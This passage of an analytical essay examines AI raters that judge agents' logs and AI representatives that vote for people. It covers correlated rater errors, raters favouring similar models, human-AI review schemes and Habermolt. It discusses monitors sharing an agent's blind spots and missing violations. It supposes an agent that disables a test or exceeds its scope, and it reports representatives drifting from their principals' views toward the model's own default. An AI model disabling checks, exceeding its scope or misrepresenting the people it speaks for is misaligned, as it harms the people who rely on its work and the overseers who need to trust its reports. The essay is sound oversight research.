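Suppose each of the twelve laypeople chooses a different AI product and the correlation is 0.39, as in Kohli's first test. The twelve votes then amount to only about 2.3 independent judgements. If six of the products run on the same underlying model and always give the same answer, the figure falls to about 1.8. In both cases the delegation graph looks safely spread out because no product holds more than one delegated vote, and for the same reason a cap on each proxy's votes would change nothing.

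Choosing products from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's test, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company left seven judges worth 1.9 independent votes, because the better models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

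Weighting the models by their past accuracy barely helped either. In Kohli's tests, the best reliable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. The best single model often beat the whole panel, but finding that model requires questions with known answers.

Letting AI proxies consult one another could create more shared errors. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one model decide after reading the opinions of five others, some of which were told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading opinions, but their accuracy dropped sharply with three. This was a deliberate attack, so ordinary mistakes may spread less easily, but the result is still a reason to collect the raters' verdicts before any of them sees another's.

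### When the rater shares the agent's blind spot

An AI rater may also make the same mistakes as the agent it judges. Kim and colleagues show how this happens when one model marks another's answers without an answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, and marks a correct answer as wrong if its own answer would have been wrong. In their data, judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

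Goel and colleagues tested whether the bias extends beyond a model's own family. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to a set of difficult questions, and a multiple-choice version of the same questions measured each model's accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. To prove the cause, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

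The effect could be large for an agent's log. Suppose the agent and the rater each misread the limits of a task 20% of the time. With independent errors, the rater would miss 20% of the agent's misreadings. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, it would miss

0.2 + 0.39 × (1 − 0.2) = 51%

of them. If the agent disabled the test because it wrongly took the payments folder to include it, a rater built on a similar model might read the instructions the same way and find nothing wrong. Shared misreadings matter less if the agent's notes state the limit correctly and it crossed the limit anyway. How accurate AI raters are overall is a separate question, but an overall score can look good while the rater misses the very mistakes the agent makes.

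### An adviser that everyone can consult

The discussion so far has treated the proxies' competence as fixed. But cheap advice can also change how much work voters do themselves. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2019) studies this in companies whose shareholders vote on proposals. Proxy advisory firms sell these shareholders recommendations on how to vote, and the largest has more than 1,900 institutional clients.

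In the model, each shareholder can pay for her own research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both, or guess. Everyone wants the right decision, and the adviser is unbiased. (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* describes a later model that drops that assumption.) Shareholders who do their own research make independent mistakes, while those who follow the adviser all make the same one. Each shareholder weighs what a source costs her against how much it improves her own vote. She doesn't count how another independent judgement would benefit everyone else, so too many shareholders buy the recommendation.

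Malenko and Malenko's 2016 draft of *Proxy Advisory Firms* has an example with 35 shareholders. A shareholder who does her own research is right 65% of the time, and the adviser is right 75% of the time. Research costs 1.5% of what each share stands to gain from the proposal. Without an adviser, each shareholder has a 44.5% chance of doing research and otherwise guesses. If the adviser charges more than 2.5%, nobody buys. Between about 1.6% and 2.5%, some shareholders switch to the adviser, and below about 1.6% nobody does research.

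The draft's formulas imply that the majority is right about 79% of the time without the adviser. With a fee just below 1.6%, that falls to about 70%, because about a fifth of the shareholders follow the adviser and the rest guess. If the advice is almost free, nearly everyone follows it and the majority is right 75% of the time. In both cases the group does worse than it would without the adviser, even though the adviser is better informed than any shareholder.

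The theory predicts worse decisions when voters would otherwise have done a fair amount of research and the adviser isn't accurate enough to make up for the lost research. In the example, almost free advice helps only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. If nobody would have done any research anyway, even a mediocre adviser is better than guessing. Making imprecise advice cheaper can do harm. If the advice is very precise, an adviser with no competitors may charge so much that too few people buy it.

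An AI rater that produces a verdict on every log would be very easy to consult. The company loses little if the twelve laypeople follow the rater, since they would probably not have read the log, but it loses more if the engineers do. Three engineers who read the log independently and are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict by majority vote 78.4% of the time. If the rater is right 75% of the time, each engineer can improve her own vote by copying it, but if all three do so, the panel is right only 75% of the time.

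## How well does an AI rater judge AI behaviour in a person's place?

A layperson who hands her vote to an AI rater needs it to be right more often than she is, and her group needs some way to tell which of the rater's verdicts to doubt. Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* tests both on a task that has correct answers but is hard for people.

### Checking Gemini's facts

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters checked whether each sentence was factually accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. Then 475 people recruited online, who had no particular skill at fact-checking, judged the same sentences with the help of a web search.

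The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from people's written demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict.

The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and a single person 75.1%. The majority of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). On this task, most people would have improved their votes by delegating to the rater. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But a rater can settle most questions about a sentence by checking a web page, and may have no record of what an agent did other than the agent's log.

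### Sending the doubtful cases to people

When the rater is run many times, the share of runs that agree with its most common verdict also gives a measure of its confidence. The rater was more often right when this share was higher, so the researchers used its verdict when more than 62% of runs agreed and the majority verdict of the human raters otherwise.

People decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences under this rule. On those 280, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. On the rest, the AI rater was right about 92% of the time. Letting people decide the doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

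The gain is small, but it takes little human work. If three engineers each spend forty minutes on every log, they need a combined 200 hours to read a hundred logs, but only 30 hours to read the 15 on which the rater is least confident.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, and they acknowledge that it may not carry over fully to new ones. A more basic problem is that this kind of confidence measures only consistency. If a rater misread the limits of an agent's task in the same way on all 50 runs, its confidence score would be 100%, and nobody would check its verdict. A company that routes logs by confidence should therefore also have its engineers check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

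### What to show the people who check

The people who receive the doubtful cases could also see some of the rater's work. The researchers tested nine forms of this help, each on a separate group of about 70 people, and compared these groups with one that had no help. The table gives the accuracy of individual people on the 280 doubtful sentences.

| What people saw | All doubtful sentences | When the AI rater was right | When it was wrong |
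|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Arguments for both answers | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the rest of its row and the rater's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. People who saw the rater's reasoning and verdict did much better when it was right but worse than chance when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the information could be misleading. A bonus for accurate answers did not reduce this over-reliance. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also made people less accurate when the rater was wrong.

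Search results with selected quotes were the only help that clearly improved accuracy overall. On sentences the rater got wrong, people who saw the quotes did about as well as people without help. The researchers suggest that the quotes may sometimes have been useful even when the rater was wrong, but they did not test this.

The researchers then collected enough verdicts from people who saw the quotes to take a majority vote on each doubtful sentence. The majority was right 84.5% of the time, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because people could return from earlier rounds. In a later round, individuals working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. When these practised raters judged the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes, so the quotes no longer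 made a real difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Engineers who read logs every week are probably more like the practised raters. They may do better without an AI rater that points out the relevant lines of a log, though a layperson might benefit from one.

### Deferring to a system that seems to know more

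An earlier experiment made AI assistance look more promising. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the people or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone noticing a mistake by the model. Its advantage also shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

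Recchia and colleagues therefore wrote two-choice questions that most people would know little about, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They gave 192 people four questions each. Participants first answered alone, then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

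Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting its direct answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's was wrong, but the overall figures imply that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers. They moved less towards the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect mistakes, but not enough to make up for the correct answers they rejected.

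Half of the participants first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both answers. This made them more accurate when the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other participants, but this difference was not significant.

In a second experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and checked them through online research. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims, but the guidance again gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be right may look for evidence that supports it and give too little weight to evidence against it. A colleague who checks a mistaken verdict could therefore become more confident in it.

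The first experiment suggests that a single person would do better by delegating to the chatbot than by questioning it, but this may not be true for a group. The participants' answers imply that they were right about 82% of the time when the chatbot's direct answer was right and 38% when it was wrong. If fifteen such people voted and their errors were otherwise independent, their majority would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 75% if they all delegated to the chatbot. The independence assumption favours the majority, since some questions will mislead nearly everyone.

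### A second person only when the first disagrees

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure in which a person and a machine judge the same case separately, so the person can't over-rely on the machine's verdict because she hasn't seen it. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and settles it.

Suppose a person is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and all errors are independent. The final verdict can be correct in three ways.

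- The first person and the machine are both right, with probability *h* × *m*.
- The first person is right, the machine is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *h* × (1 − *m*) × *h*.
- The first person is wrong, the machine is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *h*) × *m* × *h*.

The accuracy of the tree is the sum of these probabilities. The procedure always needs one person, and it needs a second whenever the first disagrees with the machine, so the average number of people is

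1 + *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *m*.

If engineers are right 70% of the time and the AI rater 75% of the time, the three probabilities are 0.525, 0.1225 and 0.1575. The next table compares the result with two alternatives. In the vote among engineers, the third engineer reads the log only if the first two disagree.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average number of engineers per log |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rater alone | 75.0% | 0 |
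| Majority of three engineers | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 80.5% | 1.40 |

The tree always gives the same verdict as a majority vote among two people and the AI rater, but the second person often doesn't have to vote. If errors are independent, the tree is therefore more accurate than a vote of three people whenever the rater is more accurate than a person. The people overrule the rater only when both disagree with it, which improves accuracy as long as two people who agree are more reliable than the rater. Two engineers who agree are right 84.5% of the time, so if the rater is more accurate than that, the tree does worse than the rater alone.

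Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing collections of human and machine judgements by replaying it with many combinations of people. The last column shows how many percentage points more accurate the tree was than a majority vote of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | Machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | +10.4 |
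| Skin cancer, other images | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | +8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | Deepfake detector | +7.9 |
| Predicting rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | Simple statistical model | +2.3 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (world events) | 52 | 111 | Statistical forecasting model | +10.4 |
| ForecastBench (world events) | 422 | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.5 |

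The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it outperformed majority votes among up to fifteen people. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree on every task, so accuracy can't justify keeping people in these decisions. Berger and colleagues argue instead from accountability, since at least one person has reached every final verdict independently of the machine.

They also worked out that the tree can beat a human majority, even when the machine is slightly less accurate than a person, if people tend to make the same mistakes as one another but different mistakes from the machine. In five of the six collections, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, by more than their accuracy alone would explain. If people and the machine make the same mistakes, the first person will often confirm the machine's wrong verdict, and no second person will look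 at the case. In the engineers' example, this happens on 7.5% of logs if errors are independent and on about 11.5% if the correlation between an engineer's errors and the rater's is 0.2.

Many AI raters give a probability instead of a verdict, and whoever runs the tree can choose how high that probability must be to count as a yes. Suppose a rater estimates the probability that an agent exceeded its scope, then votes alongside two engineers, with the majority deciding. Each engineer is right 70% of the time, whether or not the agent exceeded its scope. If the company sets the cutoff so low that the rater always votes yes, the group misses a real violation only when both engineers miss it, which happens 9% of the time, but it wrongly accuses 51% of the agents that stayed within their scope. If the cutoff is so high that the rater always votes no, the two error rates swap. A cutoff between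 these extremes can use the rater's information while still favouring the mistake the company minds less.

### Letting an unsure voter keep part of its vote

A voting system could also use the machine's confidence to decide how much of a vote the machine keeps, instead of applying a yes-or-no cutoff. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) tried this with repeated answers from a single, very small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, which have up to ten options each. It answered every question 128 times, with written reasoning. The researchers divided each question's 128 answers into sixteen groups of eight and treated each group as a voter that favours its most common answer.

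The more a group's eight answers agree, the more of its vote it keeps. It keeps the whole vote if all eight are the same, about 65% if they split five to three, and about 24% if they are evenly spread over four options. The rest goes to groups with similar reasoning, as measured by a second model that turns texts into lists of numbers. Those groups pass on part of what they receive in the same way, until every share of the vote has gone to an answer.

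Delegation answered 42.2% of questions correctly, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the sixteen groups. On about a third of the questions, at least twelve groups favoured the same answer, and delegation made no difference. On the other 8,099, it corrected a wrong majority answer 366 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 185 times. A perfect method of choosing among the groups' answers would have been right on only 44.7% of questions, so delegation achieved more than a third of the possible improvement over the majority vote.

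All of the gain came from deciding how much of its vote each group should keep. Sakai and colleagues also tried directing the delegated shares towards better groups, but this never helped and lowered accuracy in 11 of the 25 versions they tested. Prompting the model to estimate how likely its own answer was to be true didn't help either, because the estimates were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Switching between delegation methods from question to question did not beat the best single method.

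These results come from one small model that got most questions wrong, so a capable AI rater may behave differently. But the DeepMind researchers also got a useful measure of confidence by running their rater repeatedly. A company deciding how far to trust a verdict should probably run the rater many times on the same case before relying on the rater's stated confidence.

### Measuring a rater when nobody knows the whole answer

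Weighting a rater's vote correctly requires an estimate of its accuracy, which normally comes from cases with known answers. In some cases no single person can supply the answer, but specialists may be able to rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from these exclusions.

Suppose an AI rater reads the logs of failed payments and says which of four parts of the software caused each failure. Each part has its own engineer, who knows only that part. For every failure, the company picks one of the four engineers at random and asks whether her part caused it. If she says no, that rules out one of the four possible answers.

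If the rater named the right part, it can't have named the one the engineer ruled out. If it was wrong, it named one of three wrong parts, and because the company picked the engineer at random, there is a one-in-three chance that it named the part she ruled out. Suppose the company collects 300 such denials, and in 30 of them the rater had blamed the part the engineer ruled out. Only about a third of its mistakes show up this way, so it probably made about 90, which puts its estimated accuracy at 210 out of 300, or 70%.

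In general, with *K* possible answers, if *q* is the share of denials in which the system had not chosen the rejected answer, its estimated accuracy is

(*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2).

In the example, *q* is 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Its standard error is about 5 percentage points, whereas 300 full answers would give a standard error of less than 3 points, because partial verdicts carry less information than full answers. The company would need almost four times as many partial verdicts to match the precision of the full answers.

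Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing questions, using the answer keys to generate the partial verdicts. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had an accuracy of 78.0% on MMLU-Pro according to the full answer key, and estimates from 300 partial verdicts averaged 77.0%. But a single estimate had a standard error of about eight points. For assigning Japanese companies to one of sixteen industries, the standard error reached sixteen points, which makes the estimate almost useless. Combining partial verdicts with a few full answers usually gave more stable results than either alone.

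No real specialists took part, so the tests don't show what happens when specialists are wrong. An engineer may deny a fault because she would rather not have caused it. If engineers deny one in ten of the faults they caused, the estimate for the rater in the example falls from 70% to about 64%, because some of its correct verdicts count as mistakes.

The method also needs questions with at least three possible answers. If the question is whether an agent exceeded its scope, ruling out "no" is the same as answering "yes". The company could instead ask which part of the system the agent changed without permission, provided that exactly one answer is correct.

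### A whole vote, a share of a vote, or only advice

If all twelve laypeople gave their votes to a rater that is right 75% of the time, it would decide alone, and the group would do worse than the three engineers. By the log-odds formula, the rater's vote should have only about 1.3 times the weight of an engineer's. In practice, it can have one vote, like each engineer, and break ties. The group is then right 81.6% of the time if errors are independent. The hybrid confirmation tree comes within about a percentage point of that with fewer than half as many engineers reading each log.

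A rater should therefore receive a person's whole vote only if it has been more accurate than she has on similar cases with known answers, and only if a limit stops it from collecting most of the group's votes. The company should repeat the comparison whenever the model changes or the agents start doing a different kind of work.

A share of the vote that varies with the rater's confidence is better than a fixed one if the rater's repeated verdicts show when it is likely to be wrong. The fact-checking rater was right about 92% of the time when it was confident and 60.5% when it wasn't. By the same formula, its confident verdicts would each get almost as much weight as three engineers combined, if each engineer is right 70% of the time, and its unsure verdicts about half as much as one engineer. Sending doubtful cases to people is a simpler version of this, in which the rater keeps either its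 whole vote or none of it. Both methods depend on people doing better than the rater on the cases it finds hard. If they don't, their verdicts only add work and mistakes.

An advisory role makes sense when people are more accurate than the AI rater, or when nobody has measured its accuracy. The evidence favours having the rater point to the relevant lines of the log without giving a conclusion. If people are to see its verdict, they should record their own first. The company should check from time to time whether the advice still helps, since it may stop helping as people gain experience.

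Until the group has agreed on what "deliberately" requires, perhaps a rater should only advise on whether the word applies. A company can test how reliably a rater finds the note in which the agent restated its limits, but doing this well is no evidence that the rater would set the standard for "deliberately" as the group would.

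## Can an AI representative vote as its principal would on a question of values?

Even if an AI rater finds every relevant line in a log, the group still has to decide how its agents should behave. Suppose the fifteen colleagues must decide whether the company's agents should refuse when a user asks them to disable a test. If Dana from customer support has no time for the meeting, an AI representative that knows her views could vote for her, but there is no answer key for checking whether it voted correctly.

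### Three substitutes for accuracy

The simplest substitute is agreement with Dana's own vote. She votes on some questions without seeing what her representative chose, and the company counts how often their votes match.

A more ambitious standard is the vote Dana would cast after reflection. She may favour refusal until an engineer tells her that it would block routine maintenance. A representative that votes against refusal would then contradict her current view but match the one she would reach after considering the engineer's explanation. To test a representative against this standard, someone has to give Dana the explanation and time to consider it, then ask her again. Her answer may depend on who explained the issue.

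The company could also compare the group's decision with the outcome of a full direct vote. Suppose nine of the fifteen people want agents to refuse and six do not. If the representatives misread three people on each side, the errors cancel and the group still casts nine votes for refusal, even though six representatives vote against their principals' wishes. If the representatives misread only two people, both of whom want refusal, the group reaches the wrong outcome by voting eight to seven against it, even though thirteen representatives vote as their principals would.

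In a large group, let *s* be the share of people on the majority side and *e* the probability that a representative misreads its principal. If the errors are independent and equally likely on both sides, the majority side can expect a share of

½ + (*s* − ½) × (1 − 2*e*)

of the votes. With *s* at 60% and *e* at 30%, that is 54%. The margin shrinks, but a large group almost always reaches the right decision as long as *e* is below one half. Errors in one direction do not cancel out. If 60 people want refusal and 40 do not, misreading eleven of the 60 is enough to reverse the result. Representatives that run on the same model may well err in the same direction, so a company should record which way they err as well as how often.

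Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by the group's outcome. They argue that matching a representative's words to what its principal would say is too strict a test, because some differences in wording never affect the decision. It can also be too lax, because small differences may build up over several rounds of discussion. Their measure is the largest gap, across a class of decision procedures, between how much participants would value the outcome their representatives produce and how much they would value the outcome they would have produced themselves. Representatives that misread three people on each side pass this test if the only procedure is a vote with equal weights, because the errors cancel. They could fail if other members can delegate to Ruth. Suppose she wants refusal but her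 representative misreads her. If two colleagues whose own representatives would have voted for refusal delegate to her instead, her representative casts all three votes against it, and refusal loses by eight votes to seven.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote in 363 emulated elections as more than 50,000 personas, based on what real voters had said about themselves. They then compared the individual votes and group outcomes with those of the real voters. In US national elections, where voters chose between two options, the AI votes matched the human ones 84.5% of the time. In the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among 33 projects for a budget of 50,000 francs, individual agreement averaged only 5.7%, on a measure that compares how two ballots order each pair of projects. The group outcomes were much closer, agreeing by about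 70% on average under two rules that aim to represent voters proportionally, and by clearly less under a rule that funds the most popular projects.

A representative wouldn't necessarily get Dana's question right 84.5% of the time just because it has two options, like the US elections. A voter's politics are a strong clue to how she votes for president, but nothing comparable reveals what she thinks about disabling tests. In the Aarau data, agreement fell most when the researchers withheld voters' stated project preferences. A company would therefore have to ask Dana about agents specifically.

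### Predicting a vote or serving an interest

A representative may be instructed to vote as Dana would, or to vote for what is best for her. Political theorists call the first kind of representative a delegate and the second a trustee. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave four language models both kinds of instruction and compared the votes.

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and the models voted for them on ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person at different times. In one version, the value of voting yes was

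*α* × short-term score + (1 − *α*) × long-term score,

with the same formula for no, and the higher value decided the vote. One biography describes a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no at 75 and 50. Her vote therefore becomes a yes as soon as the long term counts for more than half.

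The researchers also asked each model for its own vote, without giving it a biography, and called that vote the model's default. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched that default.

| | Delegate | Trustee for long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
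| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

A common error like this can reverse a majority. At these averages, a group of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats would reject the model's default by 52 votes to 48 if delegates voted on their behalf, and support it by about 72 to 28 if trustees did.

Part of the drift may come from a tendency to say yes. The researchers also gave the models a reversed wording of every policy, so that a yes meant the opposite. When their figures are averaged by wording, Claude Sonnet moved towards its default on both versions, from 58% to 74% on the original and from 57% to 70% on the reversed one. GPT-4o mini moved from 63% to 94% on the original wording, but as a trustee it matched its default only 51% of the time on the reversed one. It voted to allow genetically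 modified food for every profile, and also voted to ban it for 97% of them. The researchers suspect that this model may be too weak for the task. A company can run the same check cheaply by asking each representative every question in both wordings.

On the five policies with expert agreement, trustee votes mostly moved towards the experts' position. Fulay and colleagues see this as the benefit that comes with the bias. But the models' defaults almost always matched the experts on those policies, so the experiment can't show whether the votes moved because of better judgement or the same drift towards the default. It also can't measure fidelity, because there was no real person behind any biography to say how she would have voted.

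The trustee instructions were also about what would benefit the voter, which is different from what she values. The manager may oppose universal healthcare on principle while knowing that it would save her money. A rule about disabling tests will hardly affect Dana's welfare over thirty years, so her representative would learn very little from such scores about how to vote.

### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI representatives deliberate for real people, and reports what happened on it. A user first chats with her representative, which asks about her views and saves what it learns in a text file, its memory. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion in her name. It can also propose a joint statement, and it ranks everyone's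 proposals. A voting rule that compares the statements in pairs then picks the winner. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email shows her the action that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had 159 representatives, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions written from memory alone averaged 0.745, and opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Users who ran their own representatives, presumably on a wider range of models, got opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747. Representatives with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

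The researchers suspect that the opinions reflect the model's own view rather than the information it has about the user. That would fit the drift in the trustee experiment, but the evidence is indirect. People who agree should have similar opinions anyway, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users willing to be interviewed may hold more unusual views. The reported tests did not compare these opinions with opinions users wrote themselves, so they do not show how faithful the representatives were.

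Habermolt users could have revealed their representatives' mistakes by correcting them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own representatives ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (2026), Habermolt's two builders say that nobody bothers to check when a deliberation won't change anything.

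The few users who explained their corrections mostly softened claims they found too absolute, added considerations the representative had left out, or asked for simpler language. The site's instructions forbid representatives to hedge or use words such as "however", which may explain some of the overstatement. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The representative conceded the point but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Corrections saved to a representative's memory change only its future opinions, so a representative that gives many opinions can leave many old mistakes uncorrected.

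An interview can also shape the view it is supposed to record. The builders give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the representative asks how worried she is about children's mental health, and against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Dana's representative could get either answer about tests, depending on whether it asked first about customers' payments or about users' freedom to decide.

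### How much people tell a representative

Even a representative that asks good questions depends on what its principal is willing to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a preferred outcome, *θ*, on a numerical scale, and the AI system starts from a general assumption about what people want, *μ*. If a person reveals a share *α* of the relevant information, the representative on average argues for

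*λ*(*α*) × *θ* + (1 − *λ*(*α*)) × *μ*,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. The decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants it close to her own preference, but revealing information costs time and privacy. Her loss is the squared distance between the decision and her preference, plus that cost.

Suppose *μ* is 0 and Alice and Bob both want 3. Chen and colleagues illustrate their model with simple functions, *λ*(*α*) = *α* and a cost of −ln(1 − *α*). With these, each person reveals two-thirds of the information and the decision is 2. It falls short of 3 because each relies partly on what the other reveals. If Bob wants −3 instead, each reveals eight-ninths to keep the other's representative from pulling the decision away. The decision is then 0, the same as if they had stated their preferences directly.

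Chen and colleagues prove the general pattern that people with opposed preferences reveal more than people with similar ones. They also find that nobody reveals everything, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that full disclosure is infinitely costly. Representatives never bring the two people closer to their preferences in total than direct participation would, but they can still be worthwhile if taking part is costly enough. In both of these examples, the cost to each person must exceed about 2.1 or 2.2, in the units of the loss.

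The nine colleagues who want agents to refuse could have the same problem. If the model's default is that agents should do as users say, and each of the nine expects the others to explain why tests matter, too few representatives may learn enough to vote for refusal.

The game models how much people reveal but assumes that what they reveal is true. When the decision is an average, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Alice wants 3, Bob wants −3, and Bob's representative states his view exactly. If Alice has her representative argue for 9, the average is 3, which is what she wants. In a majority vote between two options, she gains nothing by misstating her preference, so a company that worries about honesty should prefer a yes-or-no vote. Nobody has tested these predictions on people with real representatives, and the proofs cover only two people.

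### A design for shareholders

Many people own shares through investment funds, whose managers vote on company proposals knowing little about what each investor wants. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy in a pilot programme, only 2% of those eligible did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every investor an AI representative instead.

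Each representative estimates the probability that its investor would support a proposal. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the money and adds the results. It can also round each probability to a yes or a no before weighting it, which can change the outcome of the vote. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and would support a proposal with probability 0.55, while another owns 40% and would support it with probability 0.10. Support is 60% with rounding and 37% without it (0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10).

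The proposal includes several safeguards. The fund would ask investors about their general background and about particular policies, using some open questions to bring out their reasons, and would ask again before important meetings. It would first test the representatives against investors' real votes on existing proposals. The fund would notify investors of each vote and the reasoning behind it, and they could correct their representative or update their views.

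These are sensible rules for Dana's representative too, but nobody has yet tried the design on real investors. Habermolt offers similar means of correction, and few people used them. The safeguards require attention from principals, who have representatives because they lack time. The test against real votes is more promising because it needs only a sample of votes. If 100 principals each vote on one randomly chosen question and 85 match their representatives, the company can estimate the overall rate of agreement to within about seven percentage points and check whether the 15 mismatches lean in one direction.

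### Votes that nobody considered

The case for AI representatives begins with people who would otherwise have no influence. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, imagines giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each bill, because no citizen has time to study them all. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 of Aarau's 14,310 eligible residents, about 12%, voted on the budget. Together with Vanguard's 2%, this is good evidence that most people don't take part even when they can.

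The evidence that AI representatives would speak faithfully for people who abstain is weaker. Majumdar and colleagues found that AI votes did more to restore the full group's outcome when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. But they identified likely abstainers from survey answers about digital skills, political engagement and trust, and compared the AI votes with votes these people had actually cast. People who do abstain may have different preferences.

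The case against letting an AI representative vote would remain even if it predicted its principal's preferences correctly every time. A decision can bind people partly because they took part in it, or at least authorised someone to act for them. Habermolt's builders concede that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate, and that much of the value of deliberation lies in arguing things through. Carnegie Council (2024) warns that deliberation between people's "digital twins" raises questions about the loss of human agency. On Habermolt, a ranking can even change without anyone deciding to change it, because the site places each new joint statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each representative next reviews it.

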